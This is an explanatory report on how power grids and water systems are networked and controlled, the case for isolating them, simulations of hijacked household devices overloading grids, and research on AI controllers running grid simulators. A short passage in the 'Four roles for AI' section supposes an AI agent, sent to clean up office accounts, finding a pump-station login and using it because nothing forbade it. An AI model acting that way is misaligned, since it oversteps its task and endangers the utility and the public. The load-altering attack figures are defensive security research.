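# AI, Networked Control and the Case for Disconnecting Power and Water Systems

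## How power and water systems are controlled and networked

Power grids and water systems depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and circuit breakers. Early OT ran on specialised hardware with its own communication protocols, and utilities kept it apart from other computers. They have since connected much of it to office networks, suppliers' service desks, cloud software and in some cases the open internet. Engineers now use artificial intelligence to run the equipment better, but intruders also use it to help them break into these systems.

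Governments have begun to ask whether the most vital of these systems could run without network connections. *CI Fortify* (2025), from the Australian government's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), encourages operators to be able to isolate vital operational technology from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. Whether a utility could or should do this depends on what its networks carry and what happens without them.

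### One command to a circuit breaker

Suppose a crew has to repair a power line, and an operator in a control room must first switch the line off. The operator uses a screen showing the state of the network to select the right circuit breaker, a heavy switch at a substation perhaps 80 kilometres away. The screen is part of a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the software operators use to monitor and control many remote sites. A control server turns the operator's command into a short message and sends it over fibre, radio, a telephone line or a satellite link.

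At the substation, the message reaches a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches equipment according to a stored program. Many substations use a similar device, the remote terminal unit, instead. The controller triggers the breaker's opening mechanism, the contacts separate and the line goes dead. A sensor registers the new position, and the server collects it the next time it polls the site. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, gives the usual polling interval as two to six seconds, so the operator's display always lags slightly.

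If the operator, or someone who has broken into the control room's computers, opens the wrong breaker, the controller may not stop the command. Its program may include interlocks, which are rules that block certain switching sequences, but it carries out any command that breaks no rule. Once the breaker opens, the current that the line was carrying shifts immediately to the remaining lines. An overloaded line heats up, sags and may come close enough to a tree to cause a short circuit.

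A protective relay is a local safeguard that measures current and voltage and opens a breaker when the readings cross preset limits. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) that most devices of this kind carry local programming and can act without instructions from the control centre. A relay therefore keeps working when the network is down or when the commands arriving over it are false. Relays protect equipment but do not maintain service, because each time one operates it disconnects part of the system and the load shifts to neighbouring equipment. Many relays are also on the network, where the control server can command them directly, so a capable intruder may be able to reach the relays as well as the equipment they protect.

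### Why a grid has only seconds

Electricity travels at close to the speed of light and grids store little of it, so generators must produce it at the instant customers use it. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's report on the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America, gives this as one of two basic reasons grids are hard to run. The other is that operators cannot direct alternating current down a chosen line, as a valve directs water, except with devices that are too expensive for general use. Large batteries have since eased the storage constraint but not removed it.

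A grid's frequency shows whether power generation matches demand. Alternating current repeatedly reverses direction, completing 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe, and on a conventional grid this rate depends on how fast the large generators turn. When customers draw more power than steam or falling water is feeding into the generators, the generators slow and the frequency drops; when customers draw less, it rises. NERC compares this to a water utility, where pumps fill a tank, customers drain it, and the water level represents the frequency. All the generators in an interconnected grid turn in step, so they share one frequency, and a power station failure in Ohio lowers it in Florida.

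Inertia is the energy stored in spinning generators, which slows changes in grid frequency. Denholm, Mai and colleagues (2020), in *Inertia and the Power Grid*, compare it to coasting on a bicycle. When a large power station fails, frequency falls, and it falls faster if the loss is larger or the grid has less inertia. The remaining generators slow down and convert some of their stored energy into electricity, which covers the gap for a few seconds. Those seconds give time for a response from governors, which are devices on generators that let in more steam or water when the shaft slows. The governors can stop the fall but do not return the frequency to normal.

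If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running, which is called load shedding. The trigger is 59.5 hertz in most of the United States and 59.3 in Texas, and the relays act within seconds or fractions of a second. The 59.5 hertz trigger is less than 1 per cent below the normal 60 because large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades, and because blacking out some districts is better than letting the whole system collapse.

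Inertia is a physical effect, and governors and relays act on their own measurements, so none of them needs a communications network. The network matters over the following minutes, when automatic generation control, a program that works alongside SCADA, compares the frequency and the flows to neighbouring areas with their scheduled values and signals power stations to raise or lower their output. A grid that loses its communications therefore keeps running at first, but it loses its means of correcting drift, and operators can no longer monitor it. NIST describes a hypothetical sequence in which a microwave network fails, a large generating unit goes offline because it can't be monitored and controlled, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide blackout. This is a reason not to assume that disconnection is free of risk.

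Grid operators also follow a planning rule that the system must survive the loss of a key generator or line. The rule works for breakdowns, which mostly happen one at a time, but someone with access to a control room can open several breakers at once.

Wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that do not inherently supply inertia. Denholm and colleagues think the loss is manageable. Inverters can sense a deviation and respond many times faster than a steam valve, so a grid with many of them has less inertia but also needs less. The Texas grid drew a record 58 per cent of its power from wind at one moment in 2019 and stayed reliable. However, more of the stabilising response now depends on software settings in a large number of small devices.

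### Why water has hours, and how it can still do harm

Operators often control a pump by setting a target rather than ordering it to start. For example, an operator might raise the set point for a hilltop tank from four metres of water to five. SCADA sends the new number to the PLC at the pump station, which compares it with the reading from a level sensor, runs the pump until the two match, and then stops it. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measured level feeds back into the control. A PLC can keep using the last target it received if the link to the control room fails. If the target is too high, a float switch wired directly to the pump can shut it off before the tank overflows.

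Storage tanks give water operators time to respond when pumps fail. A town can often draw on stored water for hours, which is long enough for someone to drive to the station and start a pump from its local panel. A long blackout can outlast that supply, since pumps and treatment works need electricity too. But water can hurt people in ways that electricity supply does not. Dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks when pressure in the mains falls too far, and pressure surges can burst pipes. Treatment works also add chemicals, such as chlorine to kill germs and fluoride to protect teeth, that are safe only within a certain range of doses. Customers may drink a wrong dose before anyone tests the water.

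This happened without an attacker in Sandy, Utah, in February 2019. A pump released 14 gallons of concentrated fluoride acid at a well that had not run since July 2016. According to the Deseret News, the pump's flow switch had stuck, and somebody had removed the visual alert for an alarm for a reason the city could not explain. Officials first blamed a power outage. The Associated Press (2020) reported that the later investigation mainly blamed the faulty switch and a pump that staff had set to manual during a computer hardware upgrade.

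KSL's *Sandy hit with 3 drinking water violations* reported that a water sample taken two days after the release contained 151.5 milligrams of fluoride per litre, when the legal maximum is 4. The number of people affected is less certain. KSL's *Report shows 239 people sickened in Utah fluoride overfeed; investigation continuing* gives state drinking water staff's count of 239 potential cases of exposure, which came from agencies' records that may overlap.

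Cutting the network would not have helped Sandy, because the local safeguard had failed and the pump was already in manual. Plans for running without networks also rely heavily on manual operation, in which staff run equipment by hand or from local panels, without remote or automatic control. Removing the automation can remove some of the checks it provides.

### Why utilities connected, and what the connections opened

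Utilities connect their equipment to networks largely because their pump stations and substations are spread across whole regions. Most of these sites are unstaffed, and a small water utility may have only a few operators to cover them all, so remote access saves hours of driving. Most utilities cannot repair a controller's software themselves, so they let the manufacturer log in and do it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (UK NCSC, 2026) gives two further reasons for connecting, real-time analysis of plant data and predictive maintenance, which means spotting a failing part before it breaks.

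Electric utilities have additional reasons to network their control systems. Neighbouring grid areas trade power, and every sale requires them to share meter readings and revise the schedule. Solar panels and batteries have added many more places where power enters the grid, and no utility can station staff at each one.

Ordinary office network equipment made it cheaper to connect control systems. According to NIST, this equipment replaced older proprietary systems, and control systems lost much of their isolation. Justin Fimlaid writes in Water Online's *ICS Cybersecurity 101* (November 2026) that pumps, relays and controllers that once stood alone now exchange data with cloud dashboards, mobile tablets and vendors' service portals.

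Each of these conveniences also gives attackers a possible way in. If the office network is connected to the control network to give managers production figures and billing staff meter readings, someone who steals an office password has a starting point for reaching the pumps. Vendor access can expose even more. The UK NCSC points out that on a "flat" network, one without internal divisions, a contractor who logs in to service a single machine can reach every other device. Mobile, radio and satellite links carry signals outside the site, and the same agency warns that an unsecured radio link may be missing from the network diagrams. Cloud services put data, and sometimes control functions, on another company's computers. *CI Fortify* (2026), published by ASD's ACSC as a later guide in the same series, also tells operators to record their links to other utilities and to the dispatchers who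 schedule power.

Customers' smart thermostats, car chargers and rooftop solar inverters draw or supply power, so anyone who controls enough of them at once can upset the grid's balance of supply and demand, even though the devices provide no route into the control room. The utility does not own these devices and cannot disconnect them from the internet.

### Four roles for AI

AI can control equipment, advise its operator, help an intruder, or, as an agent, act outside its assigned task. People often group these together as "AI risk to infrastructure", but they require different defences.

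AI's most direct role in these systems is control. In December 2025 the US and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners. It sorts uses of AI by the Purdue Model, the standard layering of industrial networks from field devices at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Even at level 1, among the PLCs, some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a safe state. The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and to keep a way back to conventional automation or manual operation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) names a mistake in a decentralised, AI-driven smart grid as a possible cause of a widespread blackout. This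 is a scenario, not evidence that such a blackout has happened or is likely.

When AI serves as an adviser, a person decides whether to act. A model may analyze vibration readings and recommend replacing a bearing, or forecast how the grid's frequency will move. An operator who trusts the recommendation may miss what the model missed, and may lose the skill of running the plant without it. False alarms can also tire operators. CISA and ASD's ACSC say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are almost certainly unfit to make safety decisions in OT because they can fabricate plausible readings. Some vendors now build AI into their devices in a form that may need an internet connection, so installing an AI adviser can open another path into the system.

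In an AI-assisted intrusion, people use AI models for part of a break-in, such as finding flaws in software or making sense of an unfamiliar control system. An intruder can do this even if the utility uses no AI. *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems*, a July 2026 notice from ASD's ACSC, lists advanced AI among the things making malicious actors more capable, though this is an official assessment rather than a measurement.

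An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools, rather than only answering questions. It can do damage even if nobody intends it. For example, a utility's IT department might assign an agent to clean up old accounts on the office servers. The agent could find a working login to a pump station and use it, because its task didn't forbid this and the network didn't block it.

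Removing network paths blocks remote intruders, whether or not they use AI, and stray AI agents on the office network. It doesn't protect against a faulty model inside a controller, because that model is already inside the isolated network. It also cuts off advisory systems that run in the cloud. For advisory systems, CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest a compromise in which the OT network sends data out to the model but the model has no standing access back in.

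### Degrees of decoupling

Decoupling means removing network paths to a control system, permanently or when needed. It covers several quite different measures.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | Dividing a network into zones and restricting the traffic between them | A sensor can reach its own controller and no other device in the plant. |
| Data diode | A device that physically lets data pass in one direction only | A treatment works streams pump readings to head office, and nothing can travel back. |
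| Physical separation | Control networks sharing no active equipment, such as switches or servers, with other networks | A grid company links its substations through their own switches and their own pair of fibres. |
| Isolation | The ability to disconnect vital systems from all other networks and keep the service running | Staff unplug every outside link during an attack, and the town still has water a month later. |
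| Air gap | The absence of any network connection between a control system and other networks | A plant's emergency shutdown system has no cable or radio link to anything else. |

Segmentation varies the most in strength because software usually enforces it. ASD's ACSC rates virtual networks, which divide one physical switch into several logical ones, as minimally effective for separating vital from non-vital systems and acceptable only as a stopgap. An intruder who takes over the switch can change the divisions. A data diode's hardware allows data to flow in only one direction, and no wrong setting can reverse it, but this also prevents anyone from sending commands back through it.

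ASD's ACSC distinguishes physical separation, which is how a network is wired, from isolation, which is a utility's ability to disconnect from outside networks and keep operating. The distinction matters because a company might own every switch on its control network and still find that the plant stops when staff unplug the outside cable, because a controller relied on an undocumented cloud service. A utility can also isolate its systems in stages. It can cut off remote workers when a threat first appears, then the office network, then the links to its peers, and disconnect everything only if it must.

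An air gap is the oldest arrangement. Designers traditionally air-gapped emergency shutdown systems, though NIST notes that some modern ones communicate with the ordinary control system. Updates and records still have to cross an air gap, often on a USB stick, and ASD's ACSC lists infected removable media among the risks of running a system in isolation.

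## Simulations of hijacked appliances overloading power and water systems

A utility can secure its own breakers and pumps, but it doesn't control what its customers switch on. Many air conditioners, water heaters, car chargers and garden sprinklers now respond to commands sent over the internet. Someone who hijacked enough of them could turn them all on or off at once, and the utility would have to meet the surge in demand or absorb the drop. The evidence that this could cause a blackout comes almost entirely from computer models, and the modelers disagree about how bad it would be.

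### How household devices can move a grid

Grid operators plan each day's generation by forecasting demand, which works because millions of customers decide independently when to run their heating or cooling. A botnet, a group of hijacked devices controlled by one person, removes that independence. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) lists the typical power use of an air conditioner as 1 kilowatt and of an electric water heater as 5. If 200,000 of these heaters started together, they would add 1,000 megawatts (MW) of demand, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The Mirai botnet, which flooded internet servers with traffic in 2016, infected about 600,000 devices within a few months, though they were products such as cameras, video recorders and routers, which use little power.

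Such a surge slows the generators, so the frequency falls. It also sends more current through the lines, which may overload some of them, and it can lower the voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through customers' equipment.

The effect on frequency is the easiest to calculate. In the first moments, before anything responds, the frequency changes at this rate:

f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

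Here f0 is the grid's normal frequency in hertz, and ΔP is the sudden gap between generation and demand in megawatts. S is the combined rating of the spinning generators in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the standard unit of capacity for alternating-current equipment. H is the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full rated output. H × S is therefore the total stored energy. The 2 appears because stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so a generator that slows by 1 per cent loses about 2 per cent of its energy.

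If 1,000 MW of appliances switch on at once in a 50 Hz grid with 50,000 MVA of generators and an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, the frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 50,000), or 0.125 Hz per second. Losing a 1,000 MW power station has the same effect, and switching off 1,000 MW of appliances makes the frequency rise at the same rate. With half the inertia (H of 2 seconds), the rate doubles to 0.25 Hz per second.

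In Britain, automatic load shedding begins at 48.8 Hz, 1.2 Hz below normal. With no response, the example grid would reach that point in just under ten seconds, or in half that time with half the inertia. Real grids do respond, so the formula gives only the initial rate of fall, but that rate is increasing. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) reports that Britain's grid operator now aims to keep at least 96 gigajoules of stored energy on the system, down from 140 in 2022. By the formula, a 1,000 MW surge would make the frequency start falling at 0.18 Hz per second with 140 gigajoules stored and at 0.26 Hz per second with 96.

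### The dispute over blackouts

Soltan and colleagues simulated sudden changes in demand on two models. The smaller is a simplified version of the western North American grid, with 315 MW of demand and nine nodes, the points where lines, generators and customers meet. When demand rose by about 30 per cent, the frequency fell so low that generators disconnected to avoid damage, and the whole model grid shut down in less than ten seconds. An attacker would need about 90,000 air conditioners to cause that surge. A 20 per cent drop in demand also shut the grid down, by pushing the frequency too high. During a restart, surges of 10 to 20 per cent could black out the recovering grid again, depending on how the generators were set.

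Their large model was the Polish transmission grid, with about 3,000 nodes. On data from the summer peak of 2008, a 1 per cent rise in demand, or 210 MW, overloaded a few lines. Their current shifted to other lines, which failed in turn, until 263 lines were out and 86 per cent of demand had lost power. On data from 2004, a 1 per cent rise caused one line to fail and no customers to lose power, while a 10 per cent rise cut off 46 per cent of demand. Soltan and colleagues suggest that the lines were running closer to their limits in 2008. The 86 per cent figure therefore applies only to the Polish grid under the conditions of that summer peak. They also concede that they did not fully model the existing controls that limit a failure once it starts.

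Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, added those controls to the simulation. On the same nine-node grid, a 15 per cent surge in demand disconnected every generator when there was no load shedding, but every generator stayed on when relays cut off 15 per cent of demand in two steps. They then simulated a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 nodes, which its operator did not allow them to name.

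| Change in demand | Air conditioners needed | Outcome on the regional grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1% rise (823 MW) | About 822,000 | The frequency settled slightly below normal and no protection acted. |
| 10% rise (8,227 MW) | More than 8 million | Relays cut off 5% of demand and no further lines overloaded. |
| 30% rise | About 24 million | Relays cut off 25% of demand, and parts of the grid drifted to different frequencies. |
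| 30% drop | About 24 million | Relays disconnected 25% of generation, and the frequency returned close to normal. |

These results are much milder, though a 30 per cent surge would still leave a great many people without power. The simulated attacks also leave the grid in pieces that would cope less well with the next fault. Huang and colleagues did not find a collapse of the whole system, after which a grid can take days to restart.

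They said the Polish result surprised them, because planning rules require a grid to survive the loss of its most important generator or line. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 MW in reserve in case it loses several nuclear units at once, while 1 per cent of its peak demand is only about 700 MW. On this view, a grid that collapses after a 1 per cent rise in demand was already breaking the rule. The earlier model also removed a line as soon as it was overloaded, whereas a real line's relay waits longer to act when the overload is small.

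This objection seems right to me for the 1 per cent case, but the 2019 model leans the other way in places.

In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, line relays start to act only when the current reaches twice the line's rated limit, which makes a chain of line failures less likely. The simulation also assumes that every protective device works as planned, though they acknowledge that some past blackouts began because one did not.

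In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) replied to the 2019 study, which Cardenas had co-written. They confirmed that a surge spread evenly across the grid rarely causes a blackout once the model includes protections, but argued that an attacker who knew more about the state of the grid could concentrate the surge and do far more damage with fewer devices. They tested this on a 39-node model of the New England grid, with a botnet of 150,000 devices drawing 3 kilowatts each. That is about 0.2 per cent of the grid's power at each node, or roughly 8 per cent if every device ran at once.

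In the case described in detail, voltages collapsed and a general blackout followed about ten seconds after the surge, even though the model included more types of protection than the 2019 model. Load shedding failed because it cut off customers evenly across the grid, but the shortage was in one area, and distant generators could not send enough power there to fill it.

Shekari and colleagues report a score of 93 per cent for their best method on the nine-node grid, and zero for the two earlier methods. The score combines the share of predicted blackouts that happened with the share of possible blackouts that the method found. It is not the probability of blacking out a real grid, which nobody has estimated here.

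The 2019 study simulated an evenly spread surge on a large real grid, while the 2022 study simulated a concentrated surge on small standard test grids. An evenly spread surge would probably end in controlled power cuts if the grid meets its planning rule. It is not yet known whether a concentrated surge could bring down a grid with thousands of nodes.

### What a safer margin costs

One defence is to run the generators so that power lines have spare capacity. Operators normally choose the cheapest mix of generator outputs that keeps every line within its limit at the forecast demand. If demand surges unexpectedly, the generators raise their output automatically, and a line that was already near its limit may overload. In *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) developed two methods of finding a slightly more expensive mix that prevents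 any line from overloading after a surge or drop in demand up to a chosen size.

On the 39-node New England model, the cheapest mix cost $41,264 an hour. Protecting against demand changes of up to 8 per cent raised the cost by 2.7 per cent, to $42,394, with the more thorough method and by 5.7 per cent, to $43,628, with the faster one. With the thorough method, protection against 5 per cent changes added less than 0.2 per cent to the cost, and protection against 9 per cent changes added 5.3 per cent. The faster method found no solution at 9 per cent.

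These percentages are small, but an operator would pay the added cost for every hour of protection against an event that may never happen. The calculation uses a simplified version of the power-flow equations and covers only overloaded lines. Protecting the grid's frequency requires inertia and spare generating capacity, which cost extra.

Shekari and colleagues propose changing the load-shedding rules instead, so that relays first cut off customers where the voltage is falling fastest. In their New England model, this stopped a surge from causing a blackout. It also handled a set of ordinary faults, though the researchers want more testing before anyone relies on it.

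Batteries can also help a grid withstand a sudden rise in demand. Maksud and Lakshminarayana used a 36-zone model of the British grid, published by the grid's operator, with about 40,000 MW of demand. A sudden rise of 1,027 MW, or 2.6 per cent, was enough to trigger load shedding. With 500 MW of fast-responding batteries, the threshold rose by half, to 1,541 MW. In both cases the relays cut off 5 per cent of demand and the frequency recovered, so the simulated power cut was limited. However, the data date from 2013, and the model gives every conventional generator the same fixed inertia constant of 5 seconds. It may therefore overstate the resilience of today's grid, which runs with less inertia.

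### Inverters, batteries and car chargers

A hijacked solar inverter can change supply and interfere directly with voltage, while a hijacked heater can only change demand. Inverters can adjust both the active power in alternating current, which does useful work, and the reactive power, which flows back and forth between source and load and helps maintain voltage. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Grid Trouble in Paradise* that an attacker would therefore need far fewer inverters than appliances to do similar damage.

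They also counted real devices, whereas the earlier studies had assumed a botnet. Starting from a public database of internet scans, they used a large language model to label 166,000 possible solar devices, then trained a faster program on those labels and ran it on 1.8 million more. They found 66,379 inverters, monitoring units and similar solar devices reachable from the internet, in more than 150 countries. At least 11,826 had known security flaws.

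On the Hawaiian island of Oahu, researchers found 571 exposed devices with flaws, which together controlled 41.1 MW of generation. They added the devices to a synthetic model of the island's transmission grid and calculated the most harmful settings an attacker could choose. With those settings, voltage in the model fell more than 10 per cent below normal at 18 of the 37 nodes, and 6 of the 89 lines overloaded. Voltages that low can damage motors and transformers, or cause protective relays to disconnect equipment.

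Raymaker and colleagues call this an upper bound. It assumes that one attacker controls every exposed device and coordinates them perfectly, and the calculation shows which limits would be broken but not how the relays would respond. Oahu also has no neighbouring grid to draw power from. Still, this is the only one of these studies to start from devices that someone could reach today, and the simulated attack did not need millions of them.

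A task force of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, takes a similar view of the trend in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026). The task force says that an intruder could in principle reach and change the software that a grid with many inverters depends on, though well-designed local controls can limit the effect of some attacks before anyone detects them. It also worries about AI data centres, whose demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts in a very short time. These centres increasingly adjust their use to the price of electricity, so someone could shift a very large load by falsifying or manipulating prices, without breaking into the data centre.

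Large batteries pose a problem even without an attacker. In *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025) found a persistent one-minute oscillation in frequency records from grids around the world and studied it in connection with battery control. They think it could burden grids with low inertia and many batteries, and that better control software could reduce it. These measurements suggest that the batteries in the British model would help only if their controls suited the grid around them.

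The evidence for car chargers is thinner. *DCeption* (2026) reports tests of attacks on the connection between a car and a fast charger. These attacks could slow the charging or overcharge the car. The paper also suggests what someone who controlled a whole fleet of chargers might do to the grid, but the tests did not cover that. *Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) proposes segmenting the charging companies' networks, so the barrier would be well outside the utility.

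### What the grid models leave out

Most of these simulations assume that an attacker already controls the devices, which is the hardest part of the attack, and don't estimate how likely that is. A botnet aimed at a grid needs devices inside that grid's territory, which Soltan and colleagues accept is much harder to achieve than a botnet like Mirai, whose devices could be anywhere in the world. They also note that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, so they are poorly suited to causing a sudden shock. Water heaters reach full power without this delay.

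The 2018 study also leaves out local wiring, treating each town as a single block of demand on the transmission grid. In a real town, a neighbourhood transformer or fuse might fail first, blacking out some streets and switching off the hijacked devices there.

Many models also leave out the communications network. The simplest load-shedding relays measure frequency locally, but wide-area schemes depend on messages between sites. For this reason, Forystek, Syrmakesis and colleagues (2025) built an open-source simulator that models the grid and its communications together, described in *Cyber-Physical Co-Simulation of Load Frequency Control under Load-Altering Attacks*. A study that assumes instant, reliable messages may overstate how well a grid that relies on wide-area schemes would withstand an attack.

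### Emptying a water tower with sprinklers

Internet-connected irrigation gives water systems an equivalent weakness. *Piping Botnet* (Nassi, Sror and colleagues, 2018) examined three commercial controllers that water gardens and parks according to the weather forecast. It showed on real devices that a hijacked computer on the same home network as a controller could make it water when it should not.

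They estimated the damage by multiplying the flow of one sprinkler by the number of sprinklers and the hours they ran. For the flow, they used 2.795 cubic metres an hour, the midpoint of the range in one model's specifications. At that rate, 1,355 sprinklers would use 3,787 cubic metres in an hour, slightly more than a standard water tower holds. Over six hours at night, 23,866 sprinklers would use about 400,000 cubic metres, the capacity of a small floodwater reservoir.

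The estimate assumes that all the sprinklers draw on the same tower, that no pump refills it in the meantime, and that every sprinkler keeps its full flow, although pressure would drop as thousands of valves opened on the same pipes. The tower would probably take longer to empty than estimated, but the estimate still matters because operators have much less time to respond to a pump failure when the tower is already low.

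Nassi and colleagues told the three manufacturers about the flaws in June 2018, and all three confirmed them. One decided to encrypt its controllers' connection to its servers and close a remote login.

### Why disconnecting the control room does not remove the risk

All of these attacks bypass the utility's control system. The commands travel over the internet to equipment in homes and businesses, and the disturbance reaches the utility through the power line or the water main. An air gap around the SCADA system would leave both routes open. Soltan and colleagues observe that many grid operators prefer to keep SCADA off the internet, but that security assessments have left out the demand side because it used to be predictable.

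A utility could stop the surge by disconnecting the customers, but that is itself a power cut. Nassi and colleagues argue that a water utility might likewise notice the unusual consumption but could only respond by stopping the supply, which is what the attacker wanted. The hijacked devices are also hard to find because the operator sees only the total demand from each area.

Isolation could slow recovery if done badly, because automatic generation control and wide-area load shedding depend on communications. A utility that cuts its outside connections but keeps its private network would still have both.

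Some utilities run demand-response programmes, which reduce customers' consumption at busy times. Huang and colleagues warn that these will give attackers more openings as utilities and their contractors gain direct remote control of household appliances. A utility can close this route itself by disconnecting its programme, or it can limit how much load a single command can switch. Closing the other routes is up to manufacturers, charging companies and regulators, which is why some governments restrict remote access to inverters by law. Britain plans security rules for companies that control large amounts of demand, and Maksud and Lakshminarayana offer their thresholds as a guide to which companies the rules should cover.

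## Simulations of AI running the grid

The software that runs a grid could cause a blackout by mistake, and isolating the control network would not prevent that. Researchers have studied this risk in simulators, using two kinds of AI. A learning controller favours the switching actions that worked well in earlier simulations. An agent built on a language model takes a request in ordinary language and uses engineering software to work out an answer. Most of the measured results come from work on controllers. RAND's widely quoted simulations of AI on the grid include neither kind.

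### What a controller observes and changes

Electricity spreads over every path open to it, so operators can relieve an overloaded line by changing the paths. They can do this inside a substation, where lines, generators and customers connect to metal conductors called busbars. Moving some of the lines to a second busbar redistributes the current across the surrounding network, and no power station has to change its output. Choosing the best arrangement is hard because a substation with ten connections has 2^10, or 1,024, ways to divide them between two busbars (512 if the busbars are interchangeable), and the best choice at one substation depends on the choices at the others.

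Much of this research uses the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, in which teams submit software to run a model grid. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 edition. Its grid has 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators, and each scenario covers one week in five-minute steps. At every step the software receives each line's load as a share of its limit, switch positions, generator output, planned outage dates, and a forecast of demand and renewable output for the next hour.

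The controller can then rearrange one substation and switch one line in each of three regions. It can also change the output of power stations, cut back wind and solar, and charge or discharge storage. A line that stays over its limit for more than three steps in a row disconnects, and a line at more than twice its limit disconnects at once. An opponent program also disconnects lines without warning, roughly every 32 hours in each region and for two hours on average. It is four times as likely to pick the region's most heavily loaded line as the least loaded one. The scenario ends early if the simulator cannot find a workable flow of power, which represents a blackout, or if the generators cannot make the changes the controller ordered.

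The score is weighted 80 per cent on operating cost, including the cost of any blackout, and 20 per cent on the share of available renewable energy that reaches customers. On the cost part, immediate failure scores −100 and doing nothing all week scores 0.

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by running it through many such weeks. A neural network turns each observation into a probability for every action, and at first it chooses almost at random. The simulator returns a reward after each step, for example a number that rises with the spare capacity on the lines. Training then adjusts the network to make actions with good consequences more likely. It usually judges an action by the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

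r0 + γ × r1 + γ² × r2 + …

Here r0 is the reward for the current step, r1 the reward for the next, and γ a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99 and each step lasts five minutes, a reward an hour away keeps 89 per cent of its value, and one a day away only about 6 per cent. Training therefore does little to make the controller avoid problems that build slowly. Once trained, the controller acts fast because the heavy computing was done during training.

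### From the 2019 competition to the 2026 one

*Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019) concluded from the first competition, held that year, that software could rearrange a grid in real time, especially if trained by reinforcement learning, but that an important gap to the best possible performance remained. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) described the 2020 competition in *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge*. They included staff of RTE, France's transmission company, and researchers from Google, universities and other parts of the power industry. Researchers later trained controllers against simulated attackers to prepare them for sudden outages. Others borrowed from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) continues that work.

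Hand-built controllers have kept up, though. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) proposes its own learning controller and compares it, on the 118-node grid, with an adapted version of a winning entry from 2023. That version combines switching rules, optimisation and safety heuristics, and the paper calls it particularly strong and highly specialised.

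The controller that Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered in 2026 has no learned decision rule at all. It draws up a list of possible actions, simulates the next ten minutes for each and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. To shorten the list, it uses a quick estimate of what happens when a line opens:

new flow = old flow + L × flow on the opened line

L is the share of the opened line's power that shifts to a given line. If a line carrying 60 MW opens and L is 0.5 for a neighbour carrying 70 MW, the neighbour ends up with 100 MW. The cost function penalises overloads far more than it rewards slack. A line 10 per cent over its limit counts 200 times as much as a line 10 per cent under it, and up to 800 times as much when the overloaded line is about to disconnect.

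This controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test. The team had also tried using learned components. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, the best network for ranking actions only matched the hand-written formula, and a network that chose actions directly did worse after training than before it. Models trained to predict whether a grid would still be running several hours after an action ranked a surviving action above a failing one only 57 to 61 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50. The researchers caution that this applies to the models they tried and not to learned control in general. Still, a claim that "AI" ran a simulated grid for a week may describe software that is largely hand-written.

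Krame Kadurha and colleagues also ran several versions on the same 764 practice scenarios.

| Controller | Weeks completed, out of 764 |
|---|---|
| Full controller | 706 |
| Full controller, without deliberately opening certain lines | 679 |
| No action at all | 152 |
| Only reconnecting lines | 92 |
| An existing optimisation program acting alone | 70 |

On its own, the optimisation program did worse than no action. Most of its failures came from requesting changes that generators could not make. In the full controller, a simulation checked each proposal first, which made the same program one of the most valuable parts. Removing it cut the number of completed weeks to 631. The most useful result for designers of such systems is that checking the proposals mattered as much as their quality.

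### Language models that call power-flow software

Calculating how current divides among 186 lines requires solving hundreds of equations simultaneously. A language-model agent uses power-flow software for this, which takes the generation, demand and switch positions and calculates the load on every line and the voltage at every node. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual agent design as a loop in which the agent observes the state of the system, reasons about what to do, acts through a tool and adds the result to its memory.

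Suppose an operator asks a language-model agent for help with a line that is carrying 110 MW but has a limit of 100 MW. The agent reads the grid file, picks two power stations and writes a command that shifts 20 MW of output from one to the other. The power-flow program calculates that the overloaded line would then carry 90 MW, but a neighbouring line with the same limit would carry 104 MW. The agent tries again with a 12 MW shift, which gives 98 MW on the first line and 99 MW on the second, and proposes this change to the operator. The program calculates the flows, but the language model decides what to try, which limits to apply and when to stop.

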